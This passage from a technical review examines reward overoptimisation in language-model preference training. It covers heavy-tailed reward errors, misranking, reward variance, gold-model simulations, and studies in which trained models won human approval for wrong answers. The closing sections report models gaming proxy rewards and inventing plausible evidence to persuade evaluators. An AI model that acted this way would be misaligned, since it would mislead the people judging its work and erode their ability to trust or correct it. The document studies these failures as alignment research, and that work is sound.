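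Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the base policy as close to zero as you like. Suppose a base answer has a 1/x³ chance of scoring above x, for any x of at least 1. A policy could give answers that score above 1,000 once in every hundred replies and otherwise behave like the base policy. This would raise the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead gave answers that score above a million once in every 100,000 replies, the average would rise by the same amount, but the KL divergence would be 0.0003 nats. With normally distributed rewards of the same variance, that rise would require a KL divergence of at least 150 nats.

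A KL penalty hardly discourages such a policy. Because all but one in 100,000 of its replies are ordinary, its average quality is almost the same as the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, in which the reward can be arbitrarily high while quality is no better than before training. Despite the name, quality does not fall below the base policy's.

They also studied a simpler kind of optimisation, which accepts only answers that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, average quality returns to the base level as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and its tail is lighter than any exponential, average quality rises without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. They proved a similar result for KL-penalised training with light-tailed errors.

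A small example shows how accuracy can rise and then return to its starting level. Suppose half of the base policy's answers are correct and score 1, and the other half are wrong and score 0. One answer in a hundred, correct or not, also triggers a glitch that adds a huge bonus. The bonuses vary so widely that the one-point difference for correctness almost never affects which of two glitched answers scores higher. Best-of-10 usually contains no glitch, and it returns a correct answer 95% of the time. Best-of-100 contains at least one glitch 63% of the time, and its accuracy is 68%. With best-of-1,000, the answer with the largest bonus nearly always wins, and accuracy is back at 50%.

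Average quality reaches a plateau when the tail of the error distribution is on the borderline between light and heavy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* works through a case in which quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. Average quality rises from 0.5 and then levels off, at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1. With power-law errors instead, average quality rises, drops sharply and returns to 0.5.

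To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with seven billion. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal. The distribution of Starling's scores for random strings was ambiguous, but a policy is unlikely to produce such strings. They also used an optimiser to search for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward, which is very little for over 13 nats of KL divergence.

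These results suggest light tails but aren't conclusive. Light-tailed rewards usually, but not always, mean light-tailed errors, no search can cover every possible answer, and the two models are small and old. Even heavy tails might not lead to the catastrophic outcome, because Kwa and colleagues proved that the bad policies exist, not that training finds them. If heavy tails do turn out to be a problem, a different penalty might help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that penalising Rényi divergence instead of KL prevents unlimited reward inflation for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones.

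### Misranking among the best answers

Even without glitches, a reward model can put answers in the wrong order, and the damage depends on where in the ranking it does so. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, measure quality as a percentile, so that q is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy and an answer with q = 0.9 beats 90% of base answers. They assume that the reward is a rearrangement of the same scale, r = f(q), which is also uniform. Under the exponential tilt, their Theorem 1 gives

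average quality = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · βe^(βu)/(e^β − 1) du.

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the answer with reward u, and the other factor is the density of that reward among the trained model's answers. (Zhang and colleagues use β for the weight of the KL penalty, which is 1/β here.) The rewards are uniform whatever f is, so the tilt gives reward u the same weight for every f, and f only determines the true quality of the answer with that reward. For the same reason, K depends only on β, so reward models can be compared at equal divergence.

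At β = 10, K is 1.3 nats. About 63% of the trained model's answers then come from the top tenth of the reward ranking, and fewer than one in 10,000 come from the bottom tenth. With a perfect reward model, average quality is 0.90. If the reward model reverses the order of the worst half of the answers, average quality is still 0.90 to two decimal places. If it reverses the best half instead, average quality falls to 0.60. Both faulty reward models rank a random pair of base answers correctly 75% of the time, so overall accuracy can't distinguish them.

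Reward errors among the top-ranked answers do more harm as optimisation gets stronger. If the reward ranks the best half of answers in reverse order, average quality peaks at about 0.63 near β = 5 and then falls towards 0.5, the level of the base policy. If it reverses only the best tenth, average quality peaks at about 0.93 and settles at 0.90. Under strong optimisation, average quality approaches the true quality of the answers with the highest reward. For reversals of this kind, it ends below the base policy's level only if more than half of the ranking is reversed.

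Zhang and colleagues plotted similar curves and found that a reward model that ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly comes close to the optimum at moderate K, even if it misgrades the rest. They conclude that overoptimisation comes mainly from inaccuracy among high-reward answers. This is convincing for errors that depend only on an answer's quality, but their set-up gives all answers of equal quality the same reward, so it excludes errors that affect good and bad answers alike.

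Ordinary preference data contain little information about the top of the ranking. If developers compare random pairs of base answers, both answers fall in the top tenth only 1% of the time, yet at β = 10 most of the trained model's answers come from that tenth. A reward model whose only error was to reverse the order of the answers in the top tenth would still rank about 99% of random pairs correctly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of preference training, warns that a good fit to the preference data doesn't guarantee good results once a policy optimises the reward.

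### Rewards that barely differ

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still improve the policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low variance in the rewards of the current policy's answers to a prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random answers. It can be low even when accuracy is perfect, because accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, not on how far apart they are.

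Training by gradient steps depends on those distances. In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable parameter per answer, the push on an answer's parameter is

π(y | x) · (r(x, y) − average reward).

Suppose two answers are equally likely. If the good one scores 1 and the bad one 0, the push towards the good one is 0.25. If they score 0.51 and 0.50, the ranking is still perfect, but the push is only 0.0025. Multiplying all rewards by 100 would fix this case. The problem is harder to fix if the reward model gives all the common answers the same score and gives a high score only to an answer that the policy produces once in a million tries. The reward variance is then tiny because the policy almost never produces the high-scoring answer.

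Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small as well as the gradient, so the policy changes little for a while. A small gradient alone wouldn't prove the bound, because the gradient could grow quickly once training begins.

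They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can improve true quality arbitrarily slowly, while training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrong can improve it quickly. The inaccurate model works because it gives one good answer a much higher reward than any other, and the order of the rest hardly matters. The proof assumes exact gradients and one parameter per answer, and it shows that these cases are possible, not that accurate reward models usually work badly in training. In experiments with real language models, though, higher reward variance was associated with faster improvement.

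The same reward model may also suit one base policy and not another, because the variance in reward depends on which answers the policy tends to give. This variance can also change during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a case in which training on the true reward makes a policy settle on a mediocre answer. Once nearly all its answers are the same, the variance becomes very small and progress stalls. A faulty reward that scores the mediocre answer too low avoids the stall, and the policy moves directly to the best answer.

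Low reward variance delays improvement but does not make answers worse on its own. A policy that barely changes stays close to the base policy in quality, and training for longer or rescaling the reward may still help. Best-of-N avoids the problem because it uses only the ranks of the rewards, and Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. If best-of-N improves answers but training with the same reward does not, low variance is a likely reason. If neither helps, the base policy's answers may be too similar in quality.

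### Independent errors cannot take quality below the base

In Catastrophic Goodhart, quality falls back to the base level but no lower. This report's own short proof, below, shows that in general quality does not fall below the base level when the error is independent of quality. For one prompt, let r = q + ε as before, and suppose that q and ε are independent among the base policy's answers.

Under the exponential tilt, average quality is

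E_β[q] = E₀[q · e^(βq) · e^(βε)] / E₀[e^(βq) · e^(βε)].

Independence allows us to take the average of e^(βε) separately in the numerator and the denominator, where it cancels:

E_β[q] = E₀[q · e^(βq)] / E₀[e^(βq)].

The tilt changes average quality by Cov₀(q, e^(βq)) / E₀[e^(βq)]. This cannot be negative, because e^(βq) rises with q, and a quantity never has a negative covariance with an increasing function of itself. So the tilt cannot lower average quality. The only extra requirement is that the average of e^(βε) is finite, which is true whenever scores have an upper and a lower limit.

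For best-of-N, the earlier rank formula gives

change in average quality = N · Cov₀(q, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of base answers that score no higher than q + ε. For any fixed error, U^(N−1) rises or stays level as q rises. Averaging over the errors doesn't change that, because independence means that answers of every quality have the same distribution of errors. The result is again a covariance between q and a non-decreasing function of q, so it can't be negative. This argument makes no assumption about tails, and it covers any selection rule that never gives a higher-scoring answer less weight.

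The cancellation also means that, at a given β, tilting by a reward with independent errors achieves exactly the same quality as tilting by a perfect reward, but with a larger divergence K. If quality and error are both normal with variance 1, K is twice as large.

Average quality can therefore fall below the base policy's only if the error depends on quality or training itself does harm, for example by causing forgetting or by spreading a habit from one kind of prompt to another. It can fall from a peak without either, as the glitch example shows. An error that depends on quality isn't always harmful, because the proof also works if r is any increasing function of quality plus an independent error. For example, a reward model that compresses the scale by underrating excellent answers and overrating terrible ones still can't take average quality below the base policy's.

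Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) appear to contradict this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They argue that a highly capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to the true one can do far worse than an agent that knows nothing. In their example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent one that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to get the images that score highest. The two results are compatible because the superintelligent robot reaches outcomes that random behaviour would practically never produce. Independence among a base policy's ordinary answers is weak evidence about answers so rare that nobody has seen one, and strong optimisation may find those.

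### When the error depends on quality

Dependence can be harmful even if the reward is right on average at every level of quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct and wrong answers whose rewards are both normal. If correct answers have the higher mean, μ_c > μ_w, but wrong ones have the wider spread, σ_w > σ_c, best-of-N first improves accuracy and then ruins it. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

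N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

Suppose rewards for correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while rewards for wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If a correct answer has a quality of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average error is zero for both, yet N* is only about seven. If the standard deviation for wrong answers were 1.25 instead, N* would be about 3,000, and a test with a few dozen draws might well show no problem.

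The table compares this case with two in which the error is independent of quality. In all three cases, half of the base policy's answers are correct. The figures show the share of best-of-N's selected answers that are correct.

| Answers drawn | Normal error, equally wide for all answers | Rare, huge glitches, equally likely for all answers | Normal error, wider for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
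| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 95% | 63% |
| 100 | 94% | 68% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 50% | 21% |

Only the last column goes below 50%, although its errors are normal and therefore light-tailed. At ten draws it still looks like a success.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) proves a more general version. If the error is normal with mean zero but its spread varies with quality, then as N grows, best-of-N returns answers of the quality where the spread is widest. If that quality is below average, the result is worse than picking an answer at random. For example, if the spread is proportional to the absolute value of the quality score and scores run from −2 to 1, errors are widest at −2, so with enough draws best-of-N returns the worst answers available.

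Stricter selection can still lower average quality when the errors have the same variance at every level of quality. *On Goodhart's law* gives an example in which the errors have equal variance and a mean of zero at every level, but a heavier tail where quality is lower. In this example, average quality falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

Dependence between quality and error can reverse the usual advice to prefer light-tailed errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied a case in which large errors tend to accompany low quality. Optimisation then drives quality down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Dependence is less dangerous in another case they studied, where quality and error are jointly normal. If quality varies more than the error does, quality keeps rising under optimisation whatever the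 correlation between them.

### Dependence without biased evaluators

Biased evaluators can make a reward model's errors depend on answer quality, but such errors can also arise when the labels are unbiased. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) lists three kinds of error that remain even if developers specify the objective perfectly. The model may be unable to represent the right function (approximation error), the data may be too few or unrepresentative (estimation error), or training may stop before it reaches the best solution (optimisation error). These errors need not be equally large for good and bad answers.

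Uneven data alone can make a reward model's errors larger for some answers than for others. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem tend to resemble one another, while wrong solutions vary widely, and each kind of mistake is rare. If the comparisons include 100 examples of the correct method and four of a particular mistake, random labelling noise makes the estimated score for the mistake about five times as uncertain as the score for the correct method. When there are many kinds of mistakes, a few will by chance receive scores that are much too high, as in the last column of the table. Having fair evaluators label more examples of each mistake would reduce this problem.

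A reward model may also learn a shortcut, such as the broad link between agreement and reward that Bhattacharjee and colleagues warned of. Maier and colleagues mention that image classifiers similarly associate leaves with insects because the insects in their training photographs usually sat on plants. The labels can be sound in both cases.

Simulations give some reason to take this seriously. Gao and colleagues saw quality decline under optimisation even though a gold model had supplied all the labels, and Razin and colleagues report that true reward can fall in long training runs under similar conditions. This puzzled Kwa and colleagues at first, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't cause a decline. They think the errors most likely depend on quality, but acknowledge that some reward models may have heavy tails that their search missed. A decline from a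 peak fits either explanation. Only a decline below the base policy would rule out independent errors, and even then the training process might have caused it.

Maier and colleagues go further, arguing that because nobody can write down the true goal for a general-purpose system, nobody can tell in advance when optimisation will become harmful, and developers should assume by default that it eventually will. That seems too pessimistic for questions with checkable answers, because developers can measure how the rewards of correct and wrong answers are distributed and estimate N* before they optimise. They have no such check for open-ended advice, where an estimate of the error's tail would depend on the same evaluators whose judgement is in question.

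## Simulations with a known true reward

The theory describes errors that could make answers worse, but it doesn't show which of them real reward models make. To find out, researchers need reliable quality scores for many thousands of answers. Human scores would be expensive and might contain the bias under investigation, so researchers often simulate the evaluators.

In these simulations, researchers keep one large reward model fixed and treat its score as the true quality of an answer. This gold model compares pairs of answers, and a second reward model, the proxy, is trained on those comparisons. The researchers then optimise answers against the proxy and score the results with the gold model. Because the gold model supplies both the labels and the final scores, evaluator approval h and true quality q are the same. If the gold model gives high scores to flattery, flattery counts as quality.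 Evaluator-pleasing therefore can't cause a loss of quality, so any loss must come from the gap between the proxy and its labels, or from the training itself.

### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues published the best-known simulation of this kind in 2022. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters, all of them small by present standards. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always chose the one it scored higher, so the labels contained no noise.

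As optimisation went on, the proxy's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. Two simple formulas fitted the gold curves well. With d = √K, and the gain measured from the base policy's average score,

best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d).

The constant a mostly determines the early rise, and b mostly determines the later loss. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, and the second can't be right very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the first formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

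The formulas also imply how far past the peak optimisation must go before answers become worse than the base policy's. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero gain at d = a/b. Since K is d squared, the gain reaches zero at four times the K of the peak. A curve that peaked at N = 32, for example, would return to the base policy's level near N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, K at zero gain is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. If a best-of-N curve does fall below the base policy's level, the proxy's errors must depend on answer quality. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

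With 90,000 training comparisons, larger proxies reached a higher peak gold score. In reinforcement learning, one value of the parameter *a* fitted proxies of every size, and only *b* had to change. More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance. New comparisons helped more than longer training on the same ones. Showing a proxy the same 2,000 comparisons four times only lowered its error from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693, while 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

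A policy with six billion parameters gained less than the smaller one but didn't overoptimise sooner. Its gold score peaked at almost the same K, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The choice of method mattered more. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger K than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe K for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score instead of K.

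The reinforcement learning formula also gives a rough idea of what fresh labels could do. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and fit a new reward model before each one. Every stage gains (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)), so together they gain

d · (a − b · log d) + b · d · log k.

The last term is the benefit of relabelling. Gao and colleagues derived it, assuming that a and b stay the same from stage to stage, but did not test it.

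*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later best-of-N simulation with a different gold model, 800 prompts and 12,600 answers to each. Gold scores could decline even when the labels were noiseless. The decline was more pronounced with 25% label noise or with fewer training examples for the proxy. In some cases the gold score fell from the start.

### Methods without a separate reward model

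DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate proxy whose score can rise while quality falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same kind of comparisons. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summaries were better than those in the dataset.

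With all three methods, win rates rose with K and then fell. Under weak penalties, models did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in K. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the 2022 formula for best-of-N, fitted about equally well, so we can't choose between the two formulas from these results.

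This study extends the curve to new methods but has no gold model to define the true reward. People supplied the comparisons and GPT-4 judged the summaries, so evaluators' tastes may have contributed to the decline. A taste for long summaries is an obvious possible cause. When Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length, the curve changed but the decline remained.

Another possible explanation does not require a biased evaluator. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely answers, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each winning once. DPO's loss depends only on how probable these two answers are relative to each other. As long as they stay equally probable, the loss is equally low whether they share all of the model's probability or the model gives nearly all of it to the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a toy problem with a single comparison,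 all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

### How the best gain grows with data

Aouad and colleagues tested their prediction that the achievable gain grows as √(log M) when the number of comparisons, M, is the limiting factor. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A chat model with 4 billion parameters wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from the public Arena site; about a third of the prompts were on coding. The answers formed 300 pairs per prompt, and the training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

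For testing, the same chat model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Aouad and colleagues applied best-of-N with each proxy, for N up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached. They then fitted curves of the form a + b · f(M) to these peaks. The table gives R², the share of the variation a curve explains, for four choices of f.

| Proxy, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
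|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, noiseless, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, noiseless, exponential tilt | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Growth in proportion to √(log M) fit all ten tested combinations with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. Growth in proportion to M or √M clearly failed to fit, but √(log M) beat plain log M only narrowly. For the smallest proxy, its R² was 0.002 higher with noiseless labels, and plain log M fit slightly better with noisy labels. Statistical tests did favour √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

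The two formulas are hard to tell apart because log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 as M rises from 600 to 300,000. If both curves start and end at the same points, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. The range covers about nine doublings of the data, and each doubling adds between 10% and 13% of the rise under either formula, so a developer deciding whether to buy more labels hardly needs to know which is right.

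Aouad and colleagues created noisy labels by sampling the gold model's preferences from Bradley-Terry probabilities. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, but the slow growth with M persisted. The noise was heavy but unbiased, so the run does not test the effect of mistakes that most evaluators share.

Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so M = 600 means two prompts and M = 300,000 means a thousand. Part of the gain may therefore come from the wider range of subjects, and the experiment doesn't show how much 300,000 comparisons about two prompts would have achieved. The peaks also overstate what a developer would usually achieve, because Aouad and colleagues located them with the gold scores of the test answers, and a developer without a gold model will usually stop too early or too late.

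The theory behind the prediction assumes that quality follows a normal distribution. Aouad and colleagues found that the gold scores for all four prompts they examined had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones, so the close fits don't seem to depend on exact normality.

### When a proxy beats the true reward

Razin and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning to measure how quickly training reaches a proxy's peak, which can't be determined from the peak itself. Their gold model was ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, and their main policy had 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five proxies on gold labels, varying how many of the compared answers came from the policy itself rather than an existing dataset. They also altered the gold reward so that it still ranked every answer correctly but gave many answers almost equal scores.

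The table shows three of the five proxies, along with the altered reward and the gold reward. Accuracy is the share of pairs that a reward ranks in the same order as the gold model. All rewards are on a common scale.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained on an even mix | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
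| Proxy trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Altered gold reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The altered reward raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. During the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), a proxy raised the gold score faster than the gold reward itself did. This may be because the scores for the policy's answers had higher variance under all five proxies than under the gold model. With longer training, the proxy loses this advantage, as the gold score levels off sooner than it does under the gold reward and may fall.

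After one epoch, the rise in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward's variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These figures come from only a handful of rewards, including the altered one, which lowers the correlation with accuracy. Razin and colleagues made that reward by dividing the gold scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. The policy then had almost no signal on those prompts, so its slow progress is unsurprising. The comparison between the proxies and the unaltered gold reward is better evidence that variance matters in practice.

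High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. The model that was least accurate on a standard benchmark had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but the gold score didn't rise to match. Which of the four worked best depended on the policy.

### A reward with a deliberate bias

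In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) built the bias into the reward, the opposite of a gold-model simulation. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a formula that gave points for citations, legal jargon and length and ignored whether the answer was right. The formula is like an evaluator who judges a legal opinion by its appearance. They didn't fit it to data, so more labels could not have improved it.

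During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 and the true reward stayed near zero, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%. The true reward didn't reflect this drop because it gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no usable answer. Before training, the model was right on 50% of the questions and wrong on 40%, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterwards, it was right on 7%, wrong on 4% and gave no usable answer to the rest, for an average of 0.03.

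The collapse may be partly due to the limit on response length. The formula kept rewarding length beyond the limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the responses grew until they reached it. The model had to put its answer on the last line, which the limit then cut off. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer or had reached the limit before giving one, and they did only one training run. The flat true reward is still a fair example of what optimising a biased reward can look like.

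### The same curve from different causes

A curve of quality against optimisation pressure can't show which explanation is right, because the curve depends only on the base policy, r and q, not on evaluator approval h.

Suppose that 60% of a base model's answers to a prompt are wrong and score 0, 39% are correct and score 1, and 1% are wrong but score 2. Under the exponential tilt, the share of correct answers rises from 39% to 72% at β = 2 and then falls to 21% at β = 5. The same rise and fall would occur whether evaluators find those few wrong answers charming or judge them fairly while the proxy overrates them because it was trained on too few examples.

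Published curves show the same overlap. Gold scores rose and then fell in a 2022 study that used noiseless labels from an unbiased source, and win rates followed the same pattern in a 2024 study that used human labels. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports another rise and fall when training on rubrics, which are checklists that a judge applies to each answer. On a medical benchmark outside the training data, the gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

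Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four possible patterns from earlier theoretical work: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

The effect of adding labels is better evidence of the cause than the shape of the reward curve, because extra labels would correct an estimation error but not labellers' real preference for charming answers. Larger training sets did reduce overoptimisation in the gold-model simulations, as expected when the labels are sound.

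### The gold model's own tastes

The gold model is itself a learned judge, so its scores can be wrong. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-N selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 draws, it was a passage about a tornado, which the gold model correctly scored lower, at −0.34. But with 30,000 draws, it was a pompous description of a pothole as a "structural vulnerability", which the gold model scored at 0.55, so the simulation counts it as an improvement over the sponge.

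A gold model fitted to human comparisons can learn whatever bias they contain, and the simulation then counts that bias as quality. Simulations are therefore good for showing that a loss can occur without evaluator-pleasing, but they cannot be used to estimate how much evaluator-pleasing adds in real training. Gao and colleagues add that reward models tend to resemble one another, so a proxy may agree with a gold model more closely than it would with people. Razin and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a second gold model and found similar results, so the quirks of one model are less likely to explain them.

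In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one AI judge supplies the training reward, but a criterion counts as met in the final score only if three stronger judges from different model families all agree that it was. The panel matches human graders about as well as human graders match one another, though the paper calls it a stronger reference, "not ground truth". Both scores use the same rubrics, so a gap between them isolates the training judge's errors but wouldn't reveal a fault in the rubrics.

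Researchers can also isolate the proxy's errors with human labels. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a 2022 result in which researchers split a set of comparisons in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy on the first model's scores. After about 150,000 training samples, further increases in the first model's score no longer came with increases in the second's. A bias common to both halves would tend to raise both scores, so it can't easily explain why the scores diverged.

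### Stored answers and trained policies

Several of these simulations don't train a policy. Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-N with the exponential tilt, which they describe as an idealised form of reinforcement learning, and found nearly the same growth with M. But both methods reweighted the same 8,192 stored answers to each prompt, so their agreement is weak evidence about real training. Reweighting can't produce an answer outside the stored set, and its K can't exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats.

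A policy in training has no such limits. It can carry a habit from one prompt to another, and it can move step by step towards answers that the base policy would almost never give, where a proxy has the least training data. Aouad and colleagues leave both policy training and human preferences to future work.

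## Human evaluators compared with checked answers

Gold-model simulations exclude evaluator-pleasing by design. To find out when evaluators approve bad answers, researchers need tasks on which someone can check every answer independently, such as programming problems with a full set of tests. They measure both the correctness of the answers and how often people working under ordinary labelling conditions approve of those same answers, before and after the model's preference training.

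### Where extra approval comes from

If approval rises and correctness doesn't, evaluators may be accepting more wrong answers. They may also be accepting more right ones because the model now explains them better, which is harmless. Two rates are enough to tell these apart. Let c be the share of answers that are right, v the share that are right and approved, and w the share that are wrong and approved. An evaluator errs by approving a wrong answer or rejecting a right one, so

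approval rate = v + w

evaluation error rate = w + (c − v).

Adding the two gives w = (approval + error − c)/2. If c doesn't change, w changes by half the sum of the changes in approval and error.

A more direct measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve. It can be misleading if training changes which answers are wrong. Suppose half of a model's mistakes are obvious and half are subtle, and evaluators approve 10% of the obvious ones and 60% of the subtle ones. The false positive rate is 35%. If training removes every obvious mistake and leaves the subtle ones unchanged, the rate rises to 60%, even though the model has improved and no answer has become more persuasive. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the rate only on questions that both the old and the new model got wrong.

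*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes another precaution. For each school mathematics problem, the researchers took up to one correct and one incorrect solution from each checkpoint, so the mix of right and wrong answers stayed roughly constant even as the model improved. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution.

### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, which is now a historical result on small models. They used two tasks, QuALITY and APPS. QuALITY consists of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. They cut its four answer options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. They started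 with fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B for QuALITY and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for APPS.

They trained on three rewards, all with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO:

- For QuALITY, a general reward model fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.
- Also for QuALITY, a task-specific reward model fitted to 8,525 human judgements of answers and arguments. The people who made those judgements had no time limit.
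- For APPS, a formula that paid out if a program passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the formula imitates that habit. It correlated at 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, nearly as well as evaluators correlated with one another (0.63) and better than full correctness did (0.49).

Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups had passed a training round that removed careless judges, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which model had produced an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. An answer counted as approved if the evaluator thought it more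 than 50% likely to be correct.

Correctness barely moved under any of the three rewards. The other measures all rose:

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluation error, before and after | False positives where both models were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
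| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

If correctness is assumed to have stayed level, the formula for w attributes almost all of the extra approval to wrong answers. On APPS, the share of all programs that were wrong but approved rose by about 14 percentage points, while the share that were correct and approved did not rise. Under the task-specific reward, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approved correct answers fell by about 5, for a net rise in approval of 6 points. Evaluators judged that model's answers accurately less than half the time.

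The false positive rates on QuALITY are especially informative because each question had only two options. If two models both answered a question wrong, they had picked the same option, so only their arguments could have led evaluators to judge them differently.

Evaluators used their full three minutes on QuALITY answers from both models. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so reduced effort doesn't explain the result. Depending on the reward, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people. The APPS result has the weakest statistical support, with ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

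### What made wrong answers persuasive

The QuALITY model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was often irrelevant, and the model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other. After training, the arguments supported one option throughout, cited plausible figures or well-chosen fragments of the passage, and contained subtler errors of reasoning.

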